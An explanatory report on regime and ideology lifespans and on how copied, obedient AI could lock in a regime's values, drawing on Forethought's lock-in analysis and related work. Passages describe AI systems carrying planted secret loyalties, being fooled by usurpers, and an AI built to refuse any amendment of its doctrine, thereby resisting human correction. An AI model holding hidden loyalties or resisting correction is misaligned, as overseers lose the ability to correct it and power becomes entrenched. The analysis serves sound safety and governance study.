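# Why regimes and ideologies have failed to last, and what obedient AI would change

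## What it means for a regime or an ideology to last, and how long they have lasted

A political regime is the group that governs a state or a church, together with the rules it governs by. A regime can continue when its leaders change, as when a dynasty passes from one king to the next or a ruling party replaces its chairman. Many regimes have also tried to make a doctrine permanent, whether a religion, a theory of history or the teachings of a founder. Most lost power within a few centuries, and those that lasted longest often changed their doctrine. Historians and political scientists attribute this to causes that recur across very different societies, such as succession struggles, coups, revolts, conquest, and the slow reinterpretation of doctrine by the officials who apply it.

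Most of these causes work through people. A ruler needs officials, soldiers and police, who age, die, change their minds and sometimes change sides. Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could do this work instead, and that a government staffed by obedient AI could last far longer than any government staffed by people. Obedient AI here means AI systems that follow the instructions of whoever they serve and have no competing aims. To understand what such systems would change, it helps to know first what might last, and how long regimes and ideologies have lasted without them.

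### Leaders, regimes and doctrines

Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, hoping to end the secular regime he led. Hosni Mubarak, another officer from Sadat's inner circle, quickly replaced him, and the same leadership group kept governing by the same basic rules. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), political scientists who compiled a data set of modern autocracies, use the case to distinguish the fall of a leader from the fall of a regime.

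A regime's survival is also different from the survival of its doctrine. Ideological continuity means that the doctrine guiding decisions stays the same in substance, whoever holds office. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949, slightly longer than the Soviet party did, but it has given up much of what Mao Zedong used its power for. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping began moving the country towards a market economy, as the economist Bryan Caplan recalled on Econlib (2005).

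The Roman Empire's official doctrine outlasted the empire. In 380 the emperor Theodosius I and his co-rulers ordered their subjects to hold the Nicene faith, the account of the Trinity that a church council had adopted at Nicaea in 325. The western empire was gone within a century, and the eastern one fell to the Ottomans in 1453. Catholics, Orthodox and many Protestants still recite the 381 version of the Nicene Creed, though the western churches have added a disputed phrase. The doctrine could survive without the state that had imposed it because it had its own organisation, the Church, and later rulers adopted it for their own reasons.

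A ruler who wants both a regime and its ideology to last has two problems, and solving one can make the other worse. For example, a party that changes its doctrine whenever the doctrine becomes a burden may rule longer, but the original doctrine may not survive the changes.

### Lock-in

The strongest form of lasting is called lock-in. This report uses the definition from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which they take to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.) They define a feature of humanity's long-term future as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. Human extinction qualifies,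 so lock-in does not have to involve a government.

They worry most about the kind of lock-in they call global value lock-in. Powerful actors might have ended up adopting many different values, but once it happens they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt others. They call this lock-in permanent if it holds until the civilisation ends, but they also count shorter cases that last at least millions of years and substantially affect the value of the long-run future.

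In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave an earlier definition of lock-in, as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this wording because it depends on who is able to make a change, and it is hard to say whether beings created to dislike a change are able to make it. An AI official, for example, might have every legal and practical power to amend a constitution and never want to. They admit that their own definition treats a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions the same as a society that has reflected for a long time and is unlikely to change its mind.

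Lock-in is defined by probabilities, so a regime could in principle lock something in on its first day, and another could last a thousand years by luck without locking in anything. Past lifespans therefore cannot prove or disprove lock-in, but they give an idea of how large the yearly risk of ending has been. Stability can also be partial, as in Forethought's example of an institution whose values can change only through the decisions of a few people.

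### What the lifespan data show

Average lifespans don't show whether a state gets safer or more fragile as it ages. Researchers study this with the hazard. *Are Constitutions Like Marriage*, by Zachary Elkins in I-CONnect, explains it as the probability of death conditional on having lived to a given age. The hazard rises as people age, but it is constant for a radioactive atom, whose chance of decaying next year is the same however long it has existed.

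*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) uses data from the political scientist Rein Taagepera on 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. They lasted roughly 220 years on average. Their lifetimes fitted an exponential distribution, which is what a constant hazard produces, so a 200-year-old empire seems to have been as likely to end in a given year as a 20-year-old one.

Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, which corresponds to a yearly risk of ending of about 0.34%. If that risk were constant, half of them should have ended by about year 207, and the actual median was 210. A test of the fit gave a p-value of 0.71, which, as Ciliberti notes, only means that the data contain no significant evidence against a constant risk. The test is probably a bit lenient, because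 he took the average lifespan from the same data he tested and mentions no correction for this.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) reached a different result for premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states*. In their analysis, the risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. The main sample had 324 states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), and Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes a similar pattern in a second database of 291 polities. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions might weaken states over time, though an analysis of lifespans alone cannot show which of these contributed, if any.

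The two camps on whether states age agree that a state's risk of ending is about flat after the second century. They disagree about young states, for which the historical record is worst. A kingdom that fell apart after eight years left few inscriptions, and a list that omits such kingdoms makes young states look safer than they were. Omitting very old states also distorts the picture, by making it look as if fewer survive to a great age. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) describes how Kemp and a colleague built the database behind the main sample. They left out 30 polities whose statehood or dates were too uncertain, including Elam and Venice, two of the five longest-lived entities in Ciliberti's list.

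Other results are mixed. *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* reports that civilisations between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE aged as humans do, with most lasting a long time and then ending at fairly similar ages. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law, which would mean that the risk of ending falls with age. Yet Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says in the Washington State University release that Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years. Twenty-two cases are too few to rely on for either claim. The evidence for early ageing is suggestive, and there is very little reason to think that having lasted a long time protects a state.

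A more serious problem here is what these researchers count as an end. In Kemp's database, an end can be a full collapse of political and economic institutions, a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or just a new ruling elite. Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as one continuous empire but every Chinese dynasty as a separate one. By this count, a state ended when the Qing replaced the Ming in 1644, though the new dynasty went on examining its officials on the same Confucian classics. None of these data sets records when a doctrine ended, so they provide somewhat imprecise evidence about regimes and almost no evidence about ideologies.

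In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood found that the reigns of individual Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. That is a yearly risk of about 7%, roughly twenty times Ciliberti's figure for empires. A dynasty that lasted two or three centuries therefore had to get through many successions.

The definitions are tighter for recent autocracies. Geddes, Wright and Frantz compiled a data set that covers the 280 autocratic regimes in existence from 1946 to 2010, according to the QoG Institute, which distributes it. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), which introduced the data set, distinguishes three outcomes when an autocrat loses power: elected leaders take over, someone from the same leadership group replaces him and the regime continues, or a different group sets up a new autocracy. About half of all regime changes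 are from one autocracy to another, so the end of a regime often does not free its subjects.

The data set also sorts autocracies by type, including military regimes, party regimes, monarchies, oligarchies and various mixtures. Military regimes look especially fragile. They lose their leaders more often than other autocracies do, mostly to fellow officers, so commanding soldiers evidently doesn't guarantee a leader their obedience. When an economic crisis or mass protest arrives, the officers often negotiate their exit from power instead of using force to keep it.

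Written constitutions come closest to an attempt to bind the future by text. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton studied how long they survive in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. According to one description of the book, only half last more than nineteen years, but the publisher's description puts the figure at nine. Earlier in the project, when the collection held about 760 constitutions, Ginsburg told the Illinois News Bureau that their average age was 16 years and that there was "a lot of infant mortality". Scheffer and colleagues found the opposite pattern for states.

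Ginsburg and Melton later found that only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had reached the age of 100. Norway's had reached 200, and they credited this to how easy it is to amend, as The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reported. The Norwegian text lasted because people kept changing it, so its survival doesn't show that writing down a doctrine preserves it. Tim Lenton, another of Scheffer's co-authors, says something similar about states in the Washington State release. Some came through crises and lived much longer, "but they had to reinvent themselves in the process".

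### Why one surviving cause can decide the outcome

Suppose several independent causes can each end a regime, each with a constant yearly risk. The total yearly risk is then the sum of the separate risks, and the expected lifespan in years is one divided by the total. Adding the risks is exact only for continuous rates, but the error is negligible for yearly probabilities of a few per cent. If the total is *r*, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>.

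To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a regime has a 5% risk of ending each year. Succession crises contribute 2 percentage points, defection by officers and officials 1.5, outside powers 1, and everything else 0.5.

| Causes still at work | Total yearly risk | Expected lifespan | Chance of lasting 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 5% | 20 years | 0.7% |
| All except succession | 3% | 33 years | 5% |
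| Outside powers and everything else | 1.5% | 67 years | 22% |
| Everything else only | 0.5% | 200 years | 61% |

Eliminating the risk from succession adds 13 years to the regime's life expectancy. Eliminating defection as well adds another 33, even though defection is the smaller risk, because each removal adds more time when fewer causes of failure remain. A technology that eliminated both of these dangers, the regime's two largest, would still leave it with a shorter life expectancy than many people have.

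To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, a regime can face a total risk of ending of only about 0.007% a year (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 10,000). The smallest risk listed in the example is around 70 times that, and Ciliberti's historical average for empires is nearly 50 times that. A cause too minor for historians to list, such as one that ends one regime in ten thousand each year, would by itself cut the chance of lasting 10,000 years to 37%.

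The risk to a regime's doctrine has to be counted separately, because officials can reinterpret the doctrine into something else while the regime stays in power. Suppose the invented regime also faces a 1% yearly risk of this. With the risks from succession and defection removed, its expected time in power is still 67 years, but the expected time until it loses either power or doctrine is only 40. If every other threat to its power also disappeared, the regime would last forever and its doctrine would last a century on average.

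If states do age, the risks still add up at each age, but the lifespan is no longer one divided by the total. In practice, the causes also affect one another. A lost war encourages generals to defect, and a disputed succession encourages neighbours to intervene. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) found in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* that wars and other crises destabilise constitutional orders, which they also see as threatened by ambitious executives. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked with Scheffer, says that droughts and catastrophes are often only triggers, and that whether they bring a society down depends on its internal condition. If he is right, fixing the internal weakness would prevent many collapses that a historian would attribute to drought or invasion. But removing an internal threat can create external ones. A ruler who no longer fears his own army may start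 conflicts abroad that he would once have avoided.

The historical record also offers little evidence about slow causes of failure, and better data wouldn't change that. If a process takes eighty years to erode a doctrine, but coups and wars end most regimes sooner, few regimes will have failed from that process, however reliable it is. Without coups and wars, more regimes would last long enough for it to affect them.

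### Inherent or accidental

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan asked whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether the totalitarian states of the twentieth century were short-lived by accident. Hitler's Reich was meant to last a thousand years and lasted less than thirteen. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party fell from power in 1991. China relaxed after Mao. Caplan thought that if totalitarianism is inherently short-lived, it probably doesn't belong among the global catastrophic risks. If these states were short-lived by accident, and future totalitarians could learn from history how to prolong their rule indefinitely, he thought totalitarianism was one of the most important of those risks.

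His three cases did not all end in the same sense. Foreign armies overthrew Germany's regime. In the Soviet Union and China, the terror eased when a leader died, but the party stayed in power, and in China it still rules. The totalitarian programme was short-lived in those two countries, but three cases are too few to show whether it had to be.

The arithmetic also suggests that there is no single answer to whether regimes decay inherently or by accident. One cause of decay might be built into any government that relies on human beings, and another might be bad luck in a particular war. Forethought in effect argues that the causes are accidental. It lists foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change that favours new values, and internal rebellion as past sources of instability, and gives reasons why each might matter less in future. But it does not claim that the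 list is exhaustive, and over ten thousand years a cause it omits could end the regime. Caplan singled out two developments to fear. The political one was movement towards world government, because totalitarian states that coexist with freer ones have to expose their future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall behind. The technological one was "anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

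## How an administration of obedient AI is supposed to preserve a set of values

A regime hands its values to new people whenever it trains a judge or promotes a general, as well as at succession. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how a regime could replace nearly all of these handovers by copying AI, once AI can do the work. They argue only that this would be feasible, without recommending it, and say little about how likely anyone is to try.

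The philosopher William MacAskill condensed their argument into four steps in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant world power that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely:

1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives this AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country itself, or every military and police system might obey the constitution and consult the AGI when a case is unclear.
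3. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in several places.
4. It reloads the original AGI to check that the working systems, whose weights change as they learn, still have the goals they started with.

### Recording the values

A scripture can survive word for word while its readers disagree about what it requires. The people who wrote the Bible did not write down enough of their views for us to know what they would have thought about a dilemma that a new technology creates. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing a mind that can answer such questions. It could be a whole-brain emulation, which is a working digital copy of a particular person's brain. Without that technology, it could be an AI that has discussed edge cases at length with the regime's founders and can use a large store of data about them to predict their answers.

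MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. In a short summary of his essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive. This matters because if the stored mind only gives advice, the people who consult it can ignore the advice, however faithfully it reflects what the founders would have said.

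Keeping the stored mind intact is the easier part. Computers can hold several copies of the same data and restore any damaged copy to match the majority. The chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that each of five sites loses its copy on one day in a thousand and replaces it from the other sites within a day. If the losses are independent, the chance that all five sites lose their copies on the same day at least once in a billion years is about 0.04%.

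A computer can use the same method for calculations, doing each part several times on different hardware and passing on the most common result. The amount of hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. This depends on errors being independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the copies have to be far apart.

Digital storage already helps preserve ordinary texts, but a stored AI model could also do a job. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, observe that religions and political institutions can last for centuries partly because people can copy their key texts unchanged. They think AI might allow a regime to copy itself in the same way. The regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

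### Staffing the state and checking the staff

In the full version of the proposal, AI does every task that the institution needs to survive, from commanding the army to producing energy. People almost always have desires besides serving the institution, such as survival, status or sex. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that developers who understood AI well enough could build systems that pursue one goal more single-mindedly than people do. Such systems would still make mistakes, but they would never deliberately act to defeat the goal, and an institution with backups of everything important can survive many mistakes.

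Error correction cannot guarantee this loyalty over time. It ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but an AI official also has to learn, and learning changes the official even when it works correctly. If an AI's values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, then learning new facts might sometimes shift them. The concepts behind a goal can also shift. An AI whose goal is to protect the faith might, after two centuries of theology, have a different idea of what the faith is. These are examples of value drift, in which the aims of a person, institution or AI change gradually without anyone deciding to change them.

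The proposal's main defence against drift is to give as little power as possible to systems that have been learning for a long time. For jobs that need little memory, the institution resets its AI workers often. An AI research engineer needs months of context, so copies that have spent much less time on the problem must approve each new design. For a novel or high-stakes question, the institution restores a copy of the AI from its original stored state (a "reset copy") and asks it to judge.

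The reset copy has had no opportunity to drift, but it has no information about what has happened since its creation. Somebody has to brief it, and the briefing could determine its verdict. To check for this, the institution can start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders, and let some of them advise on how to brief the others. If their verdicts depend on the order, something has gone wrong. There is also reason to worry if a less-informed copy is given a fair summary of what a better-informed copy proposes and is confident that the proposal breaks a rule both were meant to keep.

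Working copies also face regular tests, in which other AI systems simulate a crisis or an opportunity for treason and watch what the copy does. The testers are at least as capable as the copy, so they should notice any clue that would give the test away. But some situations are impossible to fake. For example, a disloyal system could behave perfectly until it saw the factors of a number too large for the testers to factorise. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising a system whenever it meets an input that the testers could not have produced, and using tools that read its internal computations. They think such tools are more likely than not to be achievable for an institution willing to pay for them.

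Some questions may be too hard for any copy to answer, or may reliably corrupt the copies that think about them. A cautious institution could then choose an option that is clearly not catastrophic and avoid the subject afterwards. It could even ban philosophy, or stop technological progress altogether so that no new dilemmas arise. Even incoherent values could last in such a society, because nobody would be allowed to find the incoherence. A society that keeps thinking has less control over which values it ends up with. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that institutions which reflect seriously might all converge on similar behaviour, which would make it impossible to stabilise many different sets of values among them.

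In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) objected to an earlier version of the argument, in which MacAskill had emphasised that AI is potentially immortal. Hanson wrote that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal too, yet their values often change greatly, and that software is also immortal, yet "it consistently rots". He is right that a long life doesn't guarantee stable values. The reset copies are a partial answer, since an archived program doesn't change and usually stops working because everything around it has changed. But a reset copy has a similar problem after five hundred years. It must learn a great deal before it can judge anything, and that learning might change its values.

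### What the proposal assumes

Besides AGI, the argument depends on a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody has solved it yet. They think a regime that wants lock-in could manage by solving an easier version, for three reasons. Human-level AI would be enough, so the regime would not have to align anything far more intelligent than people. Its AI's values would only have to be similar to its own, since the alternative is to pass those values on imperfectly to every new generation. And it could use slow, expensive methods, because it could prevent anyone else from running more powerful systems built with less care.

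That last reason also assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. A country in an arms race could not spend years studying each new model before using it. So a regime without dominance would face a harder alignment problem as well as foreign enemies. MacAskill thinks individual countries could still build such a system at home, but that it would last indefinitely only if the country became the dominant power or could stably keep a share of global power.

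The regime would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can entrench itself for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Each extension has to succeed before the previous one runs out, and a regime with a substantial yearly risk of ending might not last through many of them.

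Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about preserving information and defending a dominant institution are solid. They are less certain about building AI that has the intended values and keeping those values from drifting. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about a society that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate completely.

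### Majority votes and shared mistakes

The proposal's remedy for effectively random drift is majority voting. If each copy independently gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the majority in a panel of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority in a panel of nine is wrong about 0.09% of the time.

Now suppose that all the copies also share a flaw that makes them give the same wrong answer in 1% of cases. In those cases the vote is unanimous and wrong. Adding copies reduces the error only in the other 99%.

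| Copies voting | Majority wrong, independent errors only | Majority wrong, with a shared flaw in 1% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 1.09% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |

An institution that put a hundred unrelated questions to the largest panel it could assemble would still have about a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong. If a question it got wrong was about how to test or brief future copies, the mistake could affect every later decision.

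*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. In situations where each copy is more likely than not to be wrong, a large enough committee will almost certainly be wrong, so its error rate cannot fall below the frequency of those situations. If shared influences never push the copies below even odds of being right, a large committee still gets the right answer. The paper also shows that if the votes of *n* copies correlate at γ, their combined vote is about as steady as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, the combined vote of a thousand copies is only about as steady as that of ten independent voters.

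Today's language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the overlap is substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

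Those panels contained different models, whereas the proposal relies largely on copies of one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares the two cases using small models' rough numerical estimates. Across four data sets, the errors of two answers from the same model had correlations of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. These experiments measured factual mistakes by current models, so the results are weak evidence of how often a stored mind's values would fail. But they suggest that copies of a single mind are close to the worst choice of voters when votes are meant to be independent.

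Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose giving the copies slightly different backgrounds, which changes what the copies have read but not their original weights. A regime could instead consult AI systems of several designs. It would then have to align each design separately with the same values, and every small difference between them would be a new source of disagreement.

A shared flaw could also be deliberate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* of secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions in AI systems to serve someone other than their apparent controllers. They point out that an entire AI workforce could consist of copies of one secretly loyal system. If someone had planted the loyalty before the regime stored its original copy, every reset would restore it, and a vote among the copies would not reveal it.

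The institution could change the voting rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that when errors are correlated, a different threshold may minimise the expected loss, especially if wrongly accepting a proposal and wrongly rejecting one do different amounts of harm. A regime that feared drift above all might require all nine copies to approve any change. If each copy erred independently 10% of the time, they would approve only one in a billion bad changes, but they would block 61% of the good ones. A flaw shared by all nine could still lead them to approve a bad change.

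### Loyalty to a person, an office or a fixed text

An institution can only give orders through someone or something, so its builders have to decide who or what the AI treats as the final authority. They could choose a named person, whoever holds a certain office, or a text that nobody may amend. A stored mind counts as such a text here if nobody may alter or overrule it.

AI that is loyal to a person protects that person's hold on power. Davidson and colleagues argue that a leader with a workforce of loyal AI could replace even his closest allies. But nothing holds the leader to his own doctrine, and if he changes his mind, the state's doctrine changes too. When he dies, the AI needs instructions about whom to obey next.

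MacAskill imagines that Stalin's regime could have outlasted his death if, in the 1950s, he had been able to upload his mind or train an AI that closely imitated him. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could persist indefinitely without outside interference. That conclusion seems hasty for uploads. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that human goals are partly about oneself, so copies of one brain could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Uploaded copies of Stalin might each want to be in charge, even though they would agree about communism.

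Loyalty to an office solves the problem of the leader's death, because the AI obeys the next holder. Existing systems already have a simple version of this loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes one model specification with a "chain of command", under which a model obeys first the platform that deploys it, then the developer, then the user, whoever fills those roles. Loyalty to an office can preserve a structure of government for a long time, but each new holder can use the office to pursue a different policy.

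The AI also has to identify who holds the office, which is what people fight over in a coup or a disputed election. Davidson and colleagues ask what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal. They expect AI systems to have much less context than people by default, and to be easier to fool with false reports of recent events. A usurper who convinced the systems that he was already president might therefore not need to win over any soldiers.

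Obedient AI can directly keep a doctrine from changing only if it is loyal to a fixed text that contains the doctrine. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman include making future decisions democratically among the goals an institution could preserve. Under an AI that enforced this rule, people could still decide almost anything, as long as they did so democratically.

Ordinary law, unlike a fixed text, can be amended. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. Such agents could stop a president from breaking the law, but they would also follow whatever law the legislature passed next. A text that cannot be amended would avoid this problem, but any mistake in it would be permanent.

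Real systems are likely to mix these loyalties, which matters most when the loyalties conflict. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a government trains military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The robots sometimes carry out illegal orders that could enable a coup.

### Why corrigible AI does not freeze a doctrine

AI developers have good reasons to want their systems to be corrigible, meaning that the systems let their controllers correct, retrain or shut them down. People can then fix the problem if training has produced the wrong values. The summary of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists as its first aim not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI during the current phase of development. Anthropic also says that the constitution reflects its current thinking and will evolve (Fortune,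 2026). Despite its name, the constitution is closer to an office's instructions than to a fixed text, because the company can amend it.

Perfectly corrigible officials would apply whatever doctrine their controllers wanted that year. Making officials more obedient makes them follow their controllers more closely, but it doesn't stop the controllers' own views from changing. If each new group of controllers has a 10% chance of replacing the doctrine, the original has a 35% chance of surviving ten changes of government and a 1.5% chance of surviving forty. Corrigible AI would also apply a new doctrine everywhere at once, whereas human officials who disliked it might have delayed it or quietly ignored it.

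The reset copies and loyalty tests would not prevent this either. Controllers who can retrain the AI can also choose which version counts as the original. After adopting a new doctrine, they can store a snapshot that follows it. Every later reset would restore the new doctrine, and the tests would flag any system that still followed the old one as having drifted.

To freeze the doctrine, the builders would have to make an AI that refuses to let anyone amend the doctrine, including them. They could then no longer correct a mistake in how they had recorded their values. They might also make the AI more dangerous. A commenter in *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong discussion, mentions people who prefer models that just obey orders, because a model with long-term goals might more easily conclude that it needs to subvert human oversight. An AI built to guard an unamendable constitution has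 such a goal, and it would have to resist some human attempts to change that constitution.

A corrigible administration could still be part of a lock-in if its controllers never wanted to change anything. MacAskill considers rulers who could change their views, but won't, a central case that the term should cover. In such a case, the rulers' own stubbornness keeps the doctrine fixed, so the doctrine may not outlive them unless they are immortal or can choose successors who are as stubborn.

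## The death of rulers and the struggle to succeed them

In 1722 Peter the Great decreed that a Russian tsar could name anyone as his successor. He died three years later without naming anyone, and the guards regiments settled the succession by backing his widow. Montesquieu thought that leaving the choice to the tsar "produces a thousand revolutions". Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) quote this line at the start of *Delivering Stability*, their study of how European monarchs lost their thrones.

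Many monarchs put off naming an heir, with good reason. An heir gains from the ruler's death and has time to gather supporters who could help him hasten it. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952. But if the ruler names nobody, his supporters don't know who will reward them after he dies. Nobles and generals stay loyal partly because the ruler gives them land, offices and income, and they can't put much trust in an old man's promises if a fight for the throne will follow his death. The losers of that fight can expect prison or execution, so the contenders prepare for it while he is still alive, and some may decide it is safer to strike first.

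The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, eases both problems. Everyone knows who comes next, so the elite can unite behind him. The heir is also usually a generation younger than the ruler and can expect a long reign after him, so, in Tullock's words, "the son is wise to simply wait for his father to die".

### What primogeniture did for European kings

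To test Tullock's argument, Kokkonen and Sundell compiled data on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, and sorted the monarchs by the legal rule of succession. In some states, a small elite elected the king, usually from a single royal family. Others, mostly Slavic, practised agnatic seniority, under which a ruler's brothers inherited before any of his sons. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

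| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Primogeniture spread during the same centuries in which killing kings became rarer, so these raw figures could partly reflect when the monarchs ruled. After allowing for the date, Kokkonen and Sundell estimated that a monarch's risk of deposition at any point in his reign was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election. The figure fell to 63% when they also allowed for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and how long the state had existed. Twelve states changed their succession rule during the period. In a model that compared each state only with itself, the risk was still 66% lower under primogeniture.

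That last comparison controls for any permanent difference between states such as France and Serbia. But kings may have adopted primogeniture just after they became strong enough to impose it, in which case the comparison would attribute the effect of their strength to the law. The study also excludes any succession law that failed the first time a state used it, so a king's failed attempt to introduce primogeniture doesn't count against primogeniture. The same exclusion applies to the other two rules. An analysis of actual practice instead of law gave similar results.

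The evidence for Tullock's explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Monarchs succeeded by their brothers were four to six times as likely to have been deposed as monarchs succeeded by their sons. But a man who overthrows a king rarely hands the crown to the king's son, so the deposition partly determines who succeeds, as Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge. Comparing agnatic seniority with election is more informative because it doesn't depend on who actually took over. Within the same state, monarchs were at least 2.6 times as likely to lose the throne under seniority as under election, so an obvious heir of about the ruler's own age seems to have been worse than no obvious heir.

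Brothers could be a danger, but Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Blood Is Thicker than Water* that relatives on the whole protected monarchs from the nobility. Male relatives mainly lowered the risk of overthrow from outside the family, while female relatives lowered the risk from both outside and inside it.

Primogeniture sometimes put children or incompetents on the throne, which made states more vulnerable in war. For the first two or three centuries after a state adopted it, foreign enemies were more likely to depose its monarchs, and only after that were they less likely to. In the long run the rule seems to have helped states survive. All 11 states that kept to election or seniority throughout their existence had lost their independence by 1800, nine of them by conquest. Of the 19 that always practised primogeniture, ten survived and foreign enemies conquered only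 one, Mallorca. Kokkonen and Sundell call this evidence tentative, and the number of states is small.

An heir could take the throne without sharing his predecessor's beliefs. When Edward VI of England was dying in 1553, he tried to keep the country Protestant by leaving the crown to Lady Jane Grey instead of his Catholic half-sister Mary. Mary had the better legal claim, took the throne within two weeks and restored Catholicism. When she died five years later, Elizabeth inherited peacefully and made England Protestant again. Because people accepted the legal heir both times, the Tudor dynasty survived, but the official religion changed twice.

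### Dictators who die in office

Most modern dictators also avoid naming a successor. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, concluded that a dictator's death in office seldom brings the trouble observers tend to expect when one falls ill. They examined all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. According to their summary on Good Authority, 87% of the regimes were still in power a year later, and 76% five years later. When leaders left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, only 43% of regimes lasted another year and 32% another five.

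The comparison makes natural deaths look safer for regimes than they are. A coup or revolt shows that a regime was already in trouble, whereas a dictator who dies naturally in office is one nobody managed to remove. Dictators in the study who died this way had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for the others. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz give a similar explanation for the calm that follows these deaths. The people around a dying dictator have chosen to support him so far and have privileges to protect, so they quickly unite behind someone new.

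It is fairer to compare the year after a death with an ordinary year. In 13% of cases the regime fell within a year. The share of regimes surviving then dropped from 87% to 76% over the next four years, which means that only about 3.3% of the remaining regimes fell each year. So a dictator's death seems to make the following year roughly four times as dangerous as the years after that. A regime whose rulers all died after 16 years in power would go through about six such deaths in a century. If each death carried a 13% risk, the regime would probably survive any one of them but would have only a 43% chance of surviving all six.

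Institutions make a dictatorship much less likely to collapse when its leader dies. After a leader's death, 22% of highly personal dictatorships collapsed, compared with 6% of dictatorships that had a strong party or another established way of handling the succession. At those rates, a highly personal dictatorship would have a 23% chance of surviving six such deaths, and one with an established way of handling the succession would have a 69% chance. A strong party gives its members something to be loyal to besides its leader.

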